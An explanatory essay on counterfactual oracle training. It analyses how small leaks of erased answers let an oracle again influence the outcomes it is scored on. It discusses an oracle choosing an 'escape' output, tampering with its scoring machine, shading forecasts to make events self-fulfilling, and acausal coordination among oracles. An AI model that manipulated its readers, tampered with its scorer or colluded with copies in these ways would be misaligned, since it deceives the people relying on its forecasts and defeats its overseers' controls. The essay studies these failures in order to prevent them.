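# Small leaks in counterfactual oracle training and the weak incentives they create

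## How a counterfactual oracle is trained and what a leak is

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions, so people decide how to act on its answers. In training a counterfactual oracle, the operators either score an answer without anyone reading it or read it and give no score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this rule in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* because an oracle scored after people react to its answers can raise its score by influencing how they react.

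The rule depends on hidden answers staying hidden. In practice, one hidden answer in a hundred, or one in a million, might leak, which would restore a little of the old incentive. The problem of small leaks is to work out how much of the incentive returns and whether such a weak incentive changes what the system does.

### How an ordinary oracle gains from influence

The simplest way to train an oracle is to ask it a question, read the answer, wait, and reward it if the answer was right. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of forecasting a share price one week ahead. People who hear the forecast will trade on it, which moves the price. Sometimes this makes a forecast wrong that would have been right if nobody had heard it. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a trusted system forecasts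 that a company will go bankrupt within the week, and the company goes bankrupt because investors lose confidence. The system gets full reward even if the company would have survived had nobody heard the forecast.

Sometimes more than one answer would prove accurate if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would turn out to be right, but so would an answer of 0.9. The oracle's choice between them would strongly affect whether her company survives, even though she asked only for a prediction.

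The problem is worst for some of the questions people would most like to ask. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle to identify future dangers hopes people will read its predictions and act to stop them from coming true. Rewarding the oracle when its predictions come true gives it the opposite incentive, and an oracle with a lot of freedom in its wording has many ways to act on that incentive.

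Manipulation here means choosing an answer for its effect on the outcome rather than for its accuracy. An oracle can learn to do this without scheming if some answers score higher because of their effect on readers and the oracle produces those answers during training, which reinforces whatever scores well.

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a scheming oracle. They model it as an arbitrarily intelligent reward-maximiser that picks one output from a list. The list includes an output, e, that eventually gets the oracle released from confinement. Release brings the largest reward available, so any competent maximiser picks e. The model is crude, but they reason that a design that is safe with this oracle should also be safe with weaker ones.

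### The design, step by step

An operator wants to know a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. F can be anything that an automatic system can measure later. The oracle receives the question and returns a number, o. What happens to the answer then depends on whether a random event occurs. This event, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasure and write as E, has a small probability.

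If erasure does not occur, the operators shut the oracle down, give it a reward of zero, and only then look at its answer, o. The episode is therefore over before anyone can react to the answer, and the oracle can earn no more reward.

If erasure does occur, no human ever sees o. An automatic system stores it, follows F through a source that the operators chose beforehand, and, once the true value is in, pays the oracle according to how close o came. With S(F, o) for the score and I_E for an indicator that equals 1 when erasure occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the whole rule fits on one line:

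R = I_E · S(F, o)

The escape output e now earns no reward. In episodes where people read it, the reward is zero whatever they do, and in erased episodes there is nobody to persuade. Armstrong and O'Rourke add the condition that the answer must not be able to manipulate the automatic scoring system either.

The design also limits what the operators can usefully ask. They rely on the answers they read, but the oracle learns only from episodes in which they read nothing, so those episodes have to contain the information needed to score the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. Otherwise the automatic system has nothing to compare the answer with. Within that limit, the operators can put several questions into one episode and add up the scores, or ask for the most likely value of a variable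 together with its probability.

### Why the best answer is E(F|E)

The score S has to be a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the standard definition, in which a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. One example is the Brier score for yes-or-no events, −(p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects −0.21 from reporting 0.7, which is slightly better than the −0.25 she expects from reporting 0.5 or the −0.30 from reporting 1.

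For numerical questions Armstrong and O'Rourke use a family of rules, one for each strictly convex differentiable function g:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

The formula gives the height, at F, of the tangent line to the curve g at the point o. A convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when the oracle's output o equals the expected value of F. With g(o) = o², the rule becomes 2Fo − o², which differs from the squared-error score −(F − o)² only by the term F².

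Now put the pieces together for squared error. Write μ for the average of F across erased episodes and v for its variance. The expected reward is

P(E) · [ −v − (μ − o)² ]

The probability of erasure, P(E), multiplies every term, so it doesn't affect which answer is best, and the oracle can't change v. The oracle's best answer is therefore o = μ, where μ is E(F|E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle is called counterfactual because people do read the answer in most episodes, and the answer forecasts what F would be if they hadn't.

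The argument depends on one step, which Armstrong and O'Rourke write as E(F|E, o) = E(F|E). This means that once erasure has occurred, the expected outcome is the same whatever the answer was. If that fails, and the outcome's mean μ(o) and variance v(o) both depend on o, the expected score becomes −v(o) − (μ(o) − o)². The oracle can then also raise its score by giving an answer that moves the outcome closer to that answer or makes the outcome easier to predict. The F² term can no longer be ignored either, because dropping it was legitimate only while the oracle had no influence over F.

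Forecasting theory mostly assumes that a forecast can't influence the event it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find the assumption stated in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who supposed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Without this assumption, proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when predictions can affect outcomes, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, similarly shows that for yes-or-no questions, strictly proper rules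 can reward an expert for manipulating the world. Erasure supplies the condition that proper scoring needs to work, by keeping the forecast from influencing the event.

### The company experiment

In a small experiment illustrating the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke invented 26 companies and trained a network to predict each one's profit. When the prediction is erased, company i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. When the prediction goes public, investors and consumers respond to it, and the company earns 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

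The network is a multi-layer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input is a row of 26 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the position of the company in question. It learns only from erased episodes, because read episodes give it no feedback, so the horizontal axis of the published error curves shows the number of erased episodes.

The squared error goes to zero on erased episodes but not on read ones. A fully trained oracle predicts the baseline, but under the formula, making that prediction public raises the profit to 1.3 times the baseline, so the oracle is off by 30% of the baseline on every read episode. If the questions fall evenly across the companies, the average squared error on these episodes is about 19. An oracle scored on read answers would have done best by predicting different numbers. For the company with a baseline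 of 6, it would predict 10.5, the only figure that is still correct after investors have reacted to it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

The experiment is modest evidence about manipulation. The network doesn't model the investors and can influence them only through a number, and the code guarantees perfect erasure. The experiment does show a drawback of the design, since the oracle's predictions are systematically wrong when people read them.

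Heitzig objects that a person who asks an oracle a question knows she will read the reply, so the premise that nobody reads it is false from the start. Where the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig would rather let the answer influence the outcome but take away the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. The debate still matters because researchers on Scientist AI, a programme to build systems that predict and explain but pursue no aims of their own, have suggested restricting such systems to counterfactual questions of this sort. The objection seems right for the founder and her investors, where she mostly needs to know how reading the answer will affect the outcome. It is much weaker for a question about next month's rainfall, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer.

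### The same design in machine-learning terms

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the proposal in ordinary machine learning terms. Training is supervised, meaning that a simple distance measure compares the oracle's output with a label, here the true outcome. The output must have no causal influence on the process that generates the label, although that process may look at the question. Learning is online, so it continues while the system is in use. The training episodes are selected at random from all episodes. On this reading, Wei Dai notes, erasure just means that the current episode has been picked for training.

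The random selection has an earlier source in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on Arbital by the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that if the operators decide whether to train on a case only after the system has dealt with it, and the system cannot predict their decision, then it cannot notice any difference between training cases and the rest. Its good behaviour on training cases therefore carries over to the others. If the system could predict the decision, this would no longer be guaranteed, because it could answer accurately when it was going to be scored and do anything when it wasn't.

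Wei Dai first claimed that with a secure enough comparison between output and label, self-confirming predictions "can't happen", but later noted that he had changed his mind. Alex Turner, another AI-safety researcher, had objected that a physical machine computes the loss, and that this machine is not causally independent of the oracle's predictions. Wei Dai replied that storing the output in a memory buffer with minimal processing must at least make the risk much smaller. Turner is surely right that no physical arrangement cuts the connection completely. Wei Dai's reply leaves open the problem of small leaks, which is whether a nearly cut connection is nearly as good as none.

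### Two diagrams and a missing arrow

Everitt and Ortega's group drew the design as a pair of causal influence diagrams, which are charts with boxes for decisions, outcomes and rewards and arrows for cause and effect. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the score depends on what happened. These arrows form a path from the answer to the reward through the world, so the system has an incentive to influence the world and a means of doing it.

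A counterfactual oracle, in Everitt and colleagues' version, flips a biased coin after each question:

| | Read mode | Reward mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the answer | The operators | Only the scoring machine |
| Reward | Always 0 | 1 or −1, depending on correctness |
| Arrow that the design cuts | World state to reward | Answer to world state |
| What remains | Influence, with nothing to gain from it | Something to gain, with no influence |

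A companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), shows the same idea as a single diagram with two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, where nobody reads the answer. People read it in the actual copy.

In these terms, a leak is an arrow that the designers meant to cut and didn't. The diagrams are good for finding such arrows, but they don't show how much influence each one carries. According to the theorem behind them, an incentive to control some part of the world can exist, for some choice of the underlying probabilities, exactly when a directed path leads from that part to the reward after irrelevant observations are removed from the diagram. A path that carries influence once in a million episodes counts as much as any other. The diagram for a counterfactual oracle with a one-in-a-million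 leak is therefore the same as the diagram for an oracle with no erasure at all, and telling the two apart requires the actual probabilities.

### Leak, leak rate and leverage

A leak is any way the answer in a scored episode can affect the outcome or the score, other than by being accurate. For example, a technician might open the log file, or an odd answer might corrupt the machine that scores it.

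The leak rate, ε, is the share of scored episodes in which the answer reaches the world despite erasure. The denominator excludes unscored episodes because they contribute nothing to the reward. Suppose erasure occurs in 1% of all episodes, and 1% of the erased answers get out. Then ε is 1%, even though only one episode in ten thousand is both scored and read. Making erasure rarer would not lower ε.

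Leak rate alone does not say how much an answer can accomplish. For that one needs the reaction function, f, which gives the expected outcome once people have read a given answer. If b is the expected outcome when nobody reads anything, then across scored episodes the expected outcome is

(1 − ε) · b + ε · f(o)

Leverage is how far this quantity moves when the answer changes. Switching from answer o to answer o′ moves it by ε · [f(o′) − f(o)], which is the leak rate times the difference the switch makes when somebody reads the answer. In the company example, an extra unit of predicted profit adds 0.6 to a public outcome, so a leak rate of 1% gives a leverage of 0.006 per unit. The formula assumes that the chance of a leak, ε, doesn't depend on the answer. If the technician is more likely to look at an alarming answer than a dull one, leverage is larger than the formula gives.

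The leak rate can be high when the oracle's leverage is low, and vice versa. An oracle that predicts eclipses would have no leverage even if newspapers printed every hidden answer, because publishing a prediction doesn't affect the moon's orbit. Armstrong and O'Rourke set no limit on what their escape output can achieve when someone reads it, so even if the leak rate is tiny, the product of the leak rate and the effect need not be.

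### The other leak, from outcome into answer

Most recent writing about leaks in AI forecasting concerns a different kind of leak. Researchers often test a forecasting model on past events so they don't have to wait for future ones, but the model may have already learned the outcomes in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this temporal knowledge leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) represents it as a back-door path in which events after the date of the supposed forecast affect the later part of the training data, and the training data affect the forecast.

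Leaks can be subtle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of asking, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can use the question only because it has already resolved, and it could have resolved by then only if the answer was no. A model that knows it is taking a retrospective test can infer the answer without remembering any news story. Telling a model to disregard what it knows doesn't help much. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a model may leave later events out of its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from knowledge of them.

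In all these cases, information about the outcome gets into the answer, which makes the model look more accurate than it is but doesn't change the event. A leak in a counterfactual oracle lets the answer affect the outcome. The model may then be exactly as accurate as it looks, because it helped bring about what it predicted. The usual fix for the first problem is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet, so that the model can't recall the result. This makes the second problem possible, because those are the only events its answer could still change.

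### What happens as leverage approaches zero

The original argument holds when leverage is zero, and the best answer is E(F|E), whereas an oracle with full leverage is an ordinary oracle and can benefit from manipulation. How the incentives change between these extremes is an open question, especially near zero, where a careful operator would hope to keep the leverage.

As a leak shrinks, manipulation might fade smoothly, so that halving the leverage roughly halves the distortion in the answers. It might vanish below some threshold, either because no manipulative answer gains enough to make up for the accuracy it loses or because the signal is lost in the noise of training. Or it might persist at full strength, if an oracle that has learned to influence its readers keeps doing so however rarely it is rewarded. What an operator can conclude from testing an oracle at a leak rate of one in a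 thousand and finding nothing wrong depends on which of these is true. If the change is smooth, the result helps estimate the distortion at larger leak rates, but if there is a threshold, it may show only that the tested rate was below it.

Which case holds depends on what answer earns the highest expected score at a given leverage, which can be calculated, and on whether training on a finite number of noisy episodes reaches that answer.

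## The routes by which an unread answer can still affect its score

An oracle's answer has leverage in a scored episode if swapping it for a different answer, with everything else unchanged, would change the expected outcome, or would change the score by more than the difference in accuracy explains. Without leverage, the oracle can gain nothing from manipulation in that episode, however strange the world in which its answer is erased.

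Erasing the answer can itself change the outcome. Suppose the operators want a profit forecast before deciding whether to invest in a company. When the forecast is erased, they delay the decision, and the company earns 5.5 instead of 6. The oracle learns to answer 5.5, which is less useful to someone who reads the answer and does invest. But the operators would have delayed whatever the hidden number was, so although erasure has changed E(F|E), E(F|E, o) still doesn't vary with o.

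A disturbance of this kind can make answers dangerous to read without giving the oracle any incentive. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai considers a hostile agent, perhaps another AI or an unfriendly government, that gains control of the oracle's training data. If this agent fixes the outcome regardless of the oracle's answer, the oracle will forecast a world that the agent has shaped, but its answer can't affect its score. The answer can affect the score if the agent rewards some answers and not others, which requires the agent to be able to see the hidden answer or work it out.

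### Someone or something reads the answer

The most obvious route is through the stored copy of the answer. A technician opens a log, or a dashboard displays a number it should have withheld, and the reader's reaction then affects the outcome the question was about. The size of the effect depends on how often someone looks and how much they can influence the outcome.

The leak rate also depends on how long the answer has to stay secret. Once the automatic system has recorded the company's profit, reading the old forecast can't change its score. If the chance of exposure is one in 100,000 per day, a next-day question has a leak rate of 0.001%, while a question about profits in 90 days has one of about 0.09%. Early leaks also leave readers more time to act.

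Programs count as readers too, because an automatic trading script that receives an erased forecast can move a price without any human seeing the forecast. A person might open one log in a thousand, but a badly configured script receives every answer until someone notices the error. If that happens on three days in a year and the scored episodes are spread evenly, the leak rate is about 0.8%.

### Asking again after an erasure

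Operators who lose an answer to erasure will be tempted to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle. Suppose the oracles are A and B, with erasure events E_A and E_B. The operators want A to forecast F in the world where nobody reads either answer, E(F | E_A, E_B). But A is scored whenever its own answer is erased, whether or not B's is, so its best answer is E(F | E_A). In most of those episodes, people go on to read B's answer.

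In the experiment with invented companies, a company with a baseline of 6 earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times the published prediction. Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of erasure and that the operators ask B only after A's answer is erased. B is scored only when both answers stay hidden, so it learns to answer 6. In 99% of A's scored episodes, people read B's 6 and the company earns 7.8. A therefore learns to answer 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8, or about 7.78. This matches neither the 6 that the company earns when nobody publishes a forecast nor the roughly 8.87 that it earns when A's 7.78 is published.

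A still can't influence its score here, because B answers 6 whatever A said. Asking again has spoiled the forecast without creating an incentive. An incentive does arise if B's answer includes A's. For example, many servers keep recent replies to save computing time, and such a server might return the erased answer when somebody repeats the question.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to repeat questions, perhaps rephrased or broken into parts, because they will want to know all the answers. The answers to related questions are logically connected, so information about a hidden prediction can leak through the others. The hidden prediction is then scored against a world that the oracle's predictions on the topic influenced. A rule against repeating a question word for word would miss most of these leaks. How much information leaks depends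 on how often the operators ask again and how closely the new answer tracks the old one. Not asking again seems a small sacrifice, since at a 1% erasure rate the operators would go without one answer in a hundred.

### Several oracles with separate random draws

The same problem can arise between two organisations even if nobody repeats a question. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts a world in which its own answer is hidden but people read the other oracle's. If published forecasts move prices, each oracle's best answer depends on the other's. The two can settle only at a fixed point, an answer that is still correct after its effect on the outcome.

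The company with a baseline of 6 shows the drift. Suppose both oracles start by forecasting 6, and each has an independent 1% chance of erasure. Profits in each oracle's scored episodes average about 7.8, because people are nearly always reading the other oracle's forecast, so each oracle's answer moves up to match. Forecasts of 7.8 then raise profits to 8.8, the next round raises them to 9.5, and the process ends at about 10.4. An ordinary oracle scored on read answers would forecast 10.5, so the two oracles end up almost exactly at the answer erasure was meant to prevent, even though erasure worked perfectly in every episode.

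Even so, neither oracle can influence the outcome it is scored on in a single episode. If B's published answer stays the same, changing A's hidden answer does not affect profits. For the founder whose startup would succeed with probability 0.1 or 0.9 depending on which forecast her investors read, two oracles could settle on either number, and neither could improve its score by switching alone. Which number they settled on would depend on where they started, and it would matter a great deal to the founder, although neither oracle had any incentive to influence the outcome.

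The size of this disturbance depends on how much people act on the other forecasts and how rarely erasure hides all of them together. If a single shared draw hid either both answers or neither, both oracles would go back to 6. Without a shared draw, adding more oracles makes the disturbance worse, because hiding one forecast among many hardly changes what people know.

### The scoring machine responds to the answer

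The scoring machine has to receive the answer, so there is always a path from the answer to the score. The danger is that the answer affects the machine other than through the comparison with the outcome. The score can then rise while the company's profit stays the same.

Alex Turner objected to relying on a secure scorer, arguing that securing it is as hard as confining the oracle. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the proposal, added that the operators can't check erased answers for tampering because they have promised not to look. They could look after recording the outcome, but people would then know the answer during later episodes.

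When Wei Dai asked Turner whether an oracle could still tamper with a very simple scorer, Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, would not optimise for tampering. Wei Dai took this to mean that the operators need to know what the network is aiming at. One network might try to reduce the real distance between its answer and the outcome, and another the error that the machine computes. The two behave identically in every episode without tampering, so the operators can't use the scores to tell them apart. He then noticed that even a network aiming at the real distance could reduce it by changing the outcome. The operators would need a network that acts as if it had no influence over the outcome even when it has some, which struck him as "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

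The more a scorer does with an answer, the more exposed it is to manipulation. A scorer that only squares the difference between two numbers is hard to manipulate. A language model that judges whether a free-text answer matches the outcome is far more exposed, because confident or flattering wording might earn a better grade for the same forecast. That seems a more likely problem today than an oracle breaking into its scoring machine.

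### The answer affects later questions or later models

An answer can have effects after its own episode ends. Its score changes the network's weights, and so changes later answers that people read. The operators may publish erased answers once the questions have resolved, and a later model may learn from them. Answers from unscored episodes also matter, because yesterday's public forecast helps shape the world in which a machine scores today's hidden one.

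An oracle that aims only at its current score takes all of this as given. It could exploit it if it cares about its accuracy across episodes, which depends on what training has produced. Hudson and Treutlein describe how such an oracle could distort its answers now to receive easier questions later, or use a later answer to help an earlier forecast come true. Suppose a hidden forecast gave a company a 90% chance of failing within three months, and a month later the operators ask about the company's credit. A gloomy public answer would make the hidden forecast more likely to come true.

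How much an oracle can do this depends on how many questions are open at once. An oracle that answers a new question every day about events 90 days ahead has about 90 forecasts open. If the erasure rate is 1%, roughly one of them will count toward its score. If each question resolves before the operators ask the next, the oracle never has an earlier forecast whose outcome it can still affect.

Some recent forecasting systems carry information forward by design. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes an agent called Milkyway, which returns to the same unresolved question as new evidence appears and uses the changes to update a lasting set of forecasting aids. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) analyses an agent's forecasting attempts for weaknesses and uses these to write harder questions later. If operators added erasure to such systems, they would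 have to keep anything derived from a hidden forecast out of both the shared memory and the process that writes questions.

### People work out what the hidden answer was

People may be able to work out an erased answer without reading it. Suppose the operators ask about all 26 invented companies on the same day, with a separate random draw to decide whether each answer is erased, and only the answer for company 12 is hidden. The other answers count down from 25 to 0 and skip 14, so anyone can fill in the missing number. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version for several questions uses one erasure event for all of them, which would hide the whole list. People could still guess the answers from last month's answers or from a copy of the same model.

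A guess of this kind affects the outcome just as a leaked answer would, since investors who guess 14 react to 14. But because the guess came from the other 25 answers, the hidden answer itself has no effect on the outcome. If the oracle had put 20 in the hidden slot, the investors would still have guessed 14 and the company would have earned the same.

People can also infer an unread answer from traces it leaves, such as the length of a stored file, the time the oracle took to write the answer, or a change in the network's behaviour after the score came in. Different answers leave different traces, so if people can read these before the outcome is settled, the oracle can influence the outcome in proportion to how much the traces reveal.

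### Influence through correlation

Rival oracles and guessed answers pass the test for zero leverage because changing one hidden answer would not affect the outcome, but the outcome still depends on how the oracle tends to answer. An oracle disposed to exaggerate about company 12 would probably exaggerate about the other companies too, and investors would then make a different guess. Similarly, two laboratories that train similar networks on similar data will probably get similar answers.

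Whether this creates an incentive depends on how the oracle makes decisions. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle causal if it counts only the effects of its own answer and takes the behaviour of other systems, including its rival's forecast, as given. An acausal oracle also counts what its choice reveals about the choices of its copies and of similar systems. It can reason that if it gives a high number, its rival probably will too, and that people will read the rival's number.

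Suppose B gives the same answer as A half the time and an unrelated answer otherwise, and people read B's forecast in nearly all of A's scored episodes. By acausal reasoning, each extra unit in A's hidden answer goes with an average of 0.3 more profit (0.5 × 0.6), while by causal reasoning it adds nothing. An ordinary 1% leak in the same example, which most operators would find alarming, gives a leverage of only 0.006, so correlation with another oracle could matter fifty times as much.

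Armstrong accepts a version of this problem in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, a short post arguing that two counterfactual oracles would defeat the design if each acted for the other's benefit. He doesn't claim that they would do so automatically, since it depends on how they make decisions, what rewards they receive and what precautions the operators take. According to a comment on the post, building only one oracle may not prevent this if that oracle isn't sure it is the only one.

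Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce causal oracles by default. But a capable acausal oracle would give the same answers as a causal one when the outcome doesn't depend on the prediction, so good scores on such questions don't show which kind training has produced. Acausal reasoning would also weaken the protection gained by having an oracle care only about its current question, because the oracle could treat its answer as evidence about how its past and future copies behave.

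These arguments require an oracle that reasons about its own copies, so their weight depends on whether training produces one. The drift of two oracles from 6 to 10.4 requires only ordinary learning from erased episodes, which makes it the more pressing reason to worry about several oracles at once, even though it involves no incentive to manipulate.

### Resolved and live questions

Except for tampering with the scorer, these routes work only if the outcome is still open when the oracle answers. Much of the recent work on training language models to forecast uses questions whose outcomes are already known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and added 100,000 generated questions in further experiments. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict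 the Future* (2025) turned 250,000 news articles into about 50,000 training questions, because waiting for events to resolve gives feedback too slowly. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a model that searches for its own evidence, and filtered out material published after each question's cutoff date.

In this kind of training, leverage over the outcome is exactly zero, so anyone can read the forecasts during training, and the operators don't need erasure. But Hudson and Treutlein point out that the training data contain no case in which a prediction affects its outcome, so the model may learn to forecast either the world as it will be once people have read the answer or the world as it would be without the answer. Both kinds of forecast earn the same score until people start to use them.

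*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) removes the forecast's influence on its score in another way, by using the market price at the time of the forecast as the training target. This price is available even if the event is still months away. It dates from the same moment as the news summary the model reads, so the forecast comes too late to affect it.

Training on live questions leaves time between the answer and the outcome. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a daily cycle with a target of 500 questions. At 20:00 a model searches the web and estimates the probability of events due the next day. The system stores these estimates, looks for the outcomes at 20:30 the following evening, computes Brier scores and updates the model. *Evolving with Open Worlds* also trains on next-day questions, generated from news on 125 websites.

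An answer in such a system could in principle affect its own score for about a day. In *FutureWorld* the effect is probably negligible, since the training loop doesn't require anyone to read a forecast before scoring it, and one of the example questions is about the highest temperature in Dallas, which a forecast would hardly change. If the forecasts were public, the effect could be much larger for a question in the accompanying benchmark about which words Google will use on its next earnings call, because a speaker who had read a forecast could decide to say the word or avoid it.

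Han and colleagues found that, over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time. Their system discards these, which changes which questions the model learns from. This is not a leak, because the lookup does not depend on the forecast. It would become one if some forecasts made an outcome harder to find, because a model could then avoid bad scores by giving such forecasts on questions it would likely get wrong.

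Web searches are a less obvious route. The model sends them before the outcome is known, and training reinforces them along with the final estimate. A search query is very unlikely to change tomorrow's news, but an operator who hides only the estimate still lets the queries out.

### Adding the routes together

Suppose an operator audits a counterfactual oracle that forecasts company profits and finds four ways a hidden answer could leak before the profit is known. In the invented figures below, "effect" means the extra profit per unit of predicted profit when the leak happens. Full publication has an effect of 0.6, as in the company example.

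| Route | Share of scored episodes | Effect | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician opens the log | 0.10% | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| Someone asks again and the server returns the stored answer | 0.10% | 0.60 | 0.00060 |
| Another forecaster uses the answer as one of its inputs | 0.05% | 0.30 | 0.00015 |
| Traders infer the answer from traces it left | 0.05% | 0.30 | 0.00015 |
| Total | 0.30% | | 0.00096 |

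The second row assumes that the operators ask again after 2% of erasures and that the server returns the old answer in 5% of those cases. If the four routes are independent, the exact leak rate is 1 − 0.999² × 0.9995², or 0.2997%, so adding the four rates is close enough. If the leaks tend to happen together, perhaps on days when security is lax, the combined rate is lower, but never below 0.10%, the rate of the largest single route.

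Leverage adds up in nearly the same way, as long as two leaks rarely happen in the same episode. The total here is 0.00096, so adding 10 to a hidden prediction raises average profit by about 0.01. Multiplying the total leak rate by the effect of full publication would have given 0.0018, almost twice as much. The technician accounts for a third of the leak rate but only about 6% of the leverage. Clearing the server's stored replies after each erasure would remove more than 60% of the leverage. Tampering with the scoring machine would need a separate entry, measured in points of score, because it does not affect profits.

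The table omits the other 95% of repeated questions, which get a fresh answer. For a company with a baseline of 6, publishing a fresh prediction of 6 adds 1.8 to profit, which at these rates raises average profit across scored episodes by about 0.034. This is more than three times the effect of adding 10 to the hidden prediction, but it doesn't depend on what the hidden prediction was. It therefore raises the honest answer from 6 to 6.034 without giving the oracle any more influence over profit.

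## How a small leak shifts the reported number

An oracle that can vary only a number can use a leak only by reporting a figure a little higher or lower than the honest one. It can't argue with whoever finds its answer or make them an offer. This makes the problem simple enough to solve exactly, and the solution is fairly reassuring. As long as the outcome responds smoothly to the number, the error in the best-scoring answer is roughly proportional to the leverage, so halving a small leak roughly halves the error.

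### The honest answer and the best-scoring answer

Suppose the operators ask how likely a concert is to sell out. If nobody sees the forecast, the chance is 90%. If the forecast leaks, a high number makes people hurry to buy tickets and a low one makes them wait. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that leaking a forecast always makes it accurate, so if people read that the chance is 95%, it becomes 95%.

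The reaction function f gives the probability of a sell-out when the oracle reports p. From here on, f averages over all scored episodes, whether or not the answer leaked. With a leak rate of 1%,

f(p) = 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × p = 0.9 + 0.01 × (p − 0.9)

The slope of this function, f′(p), measures how much leverage the report has over the outcome. Here it is 0.01, so raising the report by ten percentage points makes a sell-out 0.1 percentage points more likely.

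Here the only fixed point, where f(p) = p, is 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because people can take such a report at face value. A continuous reaction function always has at least one fixed point, and exactly one if the outcome always moves less than the report.

The score-maximising answer, called performatively optimal in the literature, is the report with the highest expected score, counting its own effect on the outcome. A leak nearly always makes this answer differ from the fixed point, which it would otherwise equal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is score-maximising.

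### Why any leverage shifts the answer

Suppose the operators use the Brier score, −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. Since a sell-out has probability f(p), the expected score is

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes unpredictability. The second term is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A leak gives the oracle some control over the second term, so it can also raise its score by making the event more predictable.

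The best report is where the slope of the expected score is zero, unless that point lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating gives 2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1) = 0, or

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The left side is the error, the gap between the report and the actual probability. The right side is the leverage times the distance of the report from 50%. That distance is at most ½, so the error is at most half the leverage.

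Even a weak influence can shift an oracle's report away from the honest answer, because the accuracy penalty is the square of the error. An error of 0.004 lowers the score by only 0.000016 points. The gain from a more predictable event is proportional to the shift, so it exceeds the penalty when the shift is small enough.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post that Treutlein and Hudson worked on, explains the incentive with a betting market. Each contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a trader who thinks the event is 90% likely buys every contract offered below 90 cents. The trader now has a stake in the event. If buying one more contract at 91 cents would make the event more likely, the trader may accept a small loss on it because the others would gain value.

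### A 90% event at different leverages

With a straight-line reaction function the answer has a simple formula. Let p* be the fixed point and α the slope, so that f(p) = p* + α(p − p*). For slopes below ½, the best report is

p = p* + α(p* − ½) / (1 − 2α)

unless that number falls outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case the oracle reports the nearer end. Chan derives an equivalent formula for a forecaster whose predictions pull the true probability toward themselves. For the concert, with p* = 0.9, it gives these values:

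| Leverage α | Report | Actual probability | Error | Gain in expected score over reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.9000 | 0.004 | 0.000016 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

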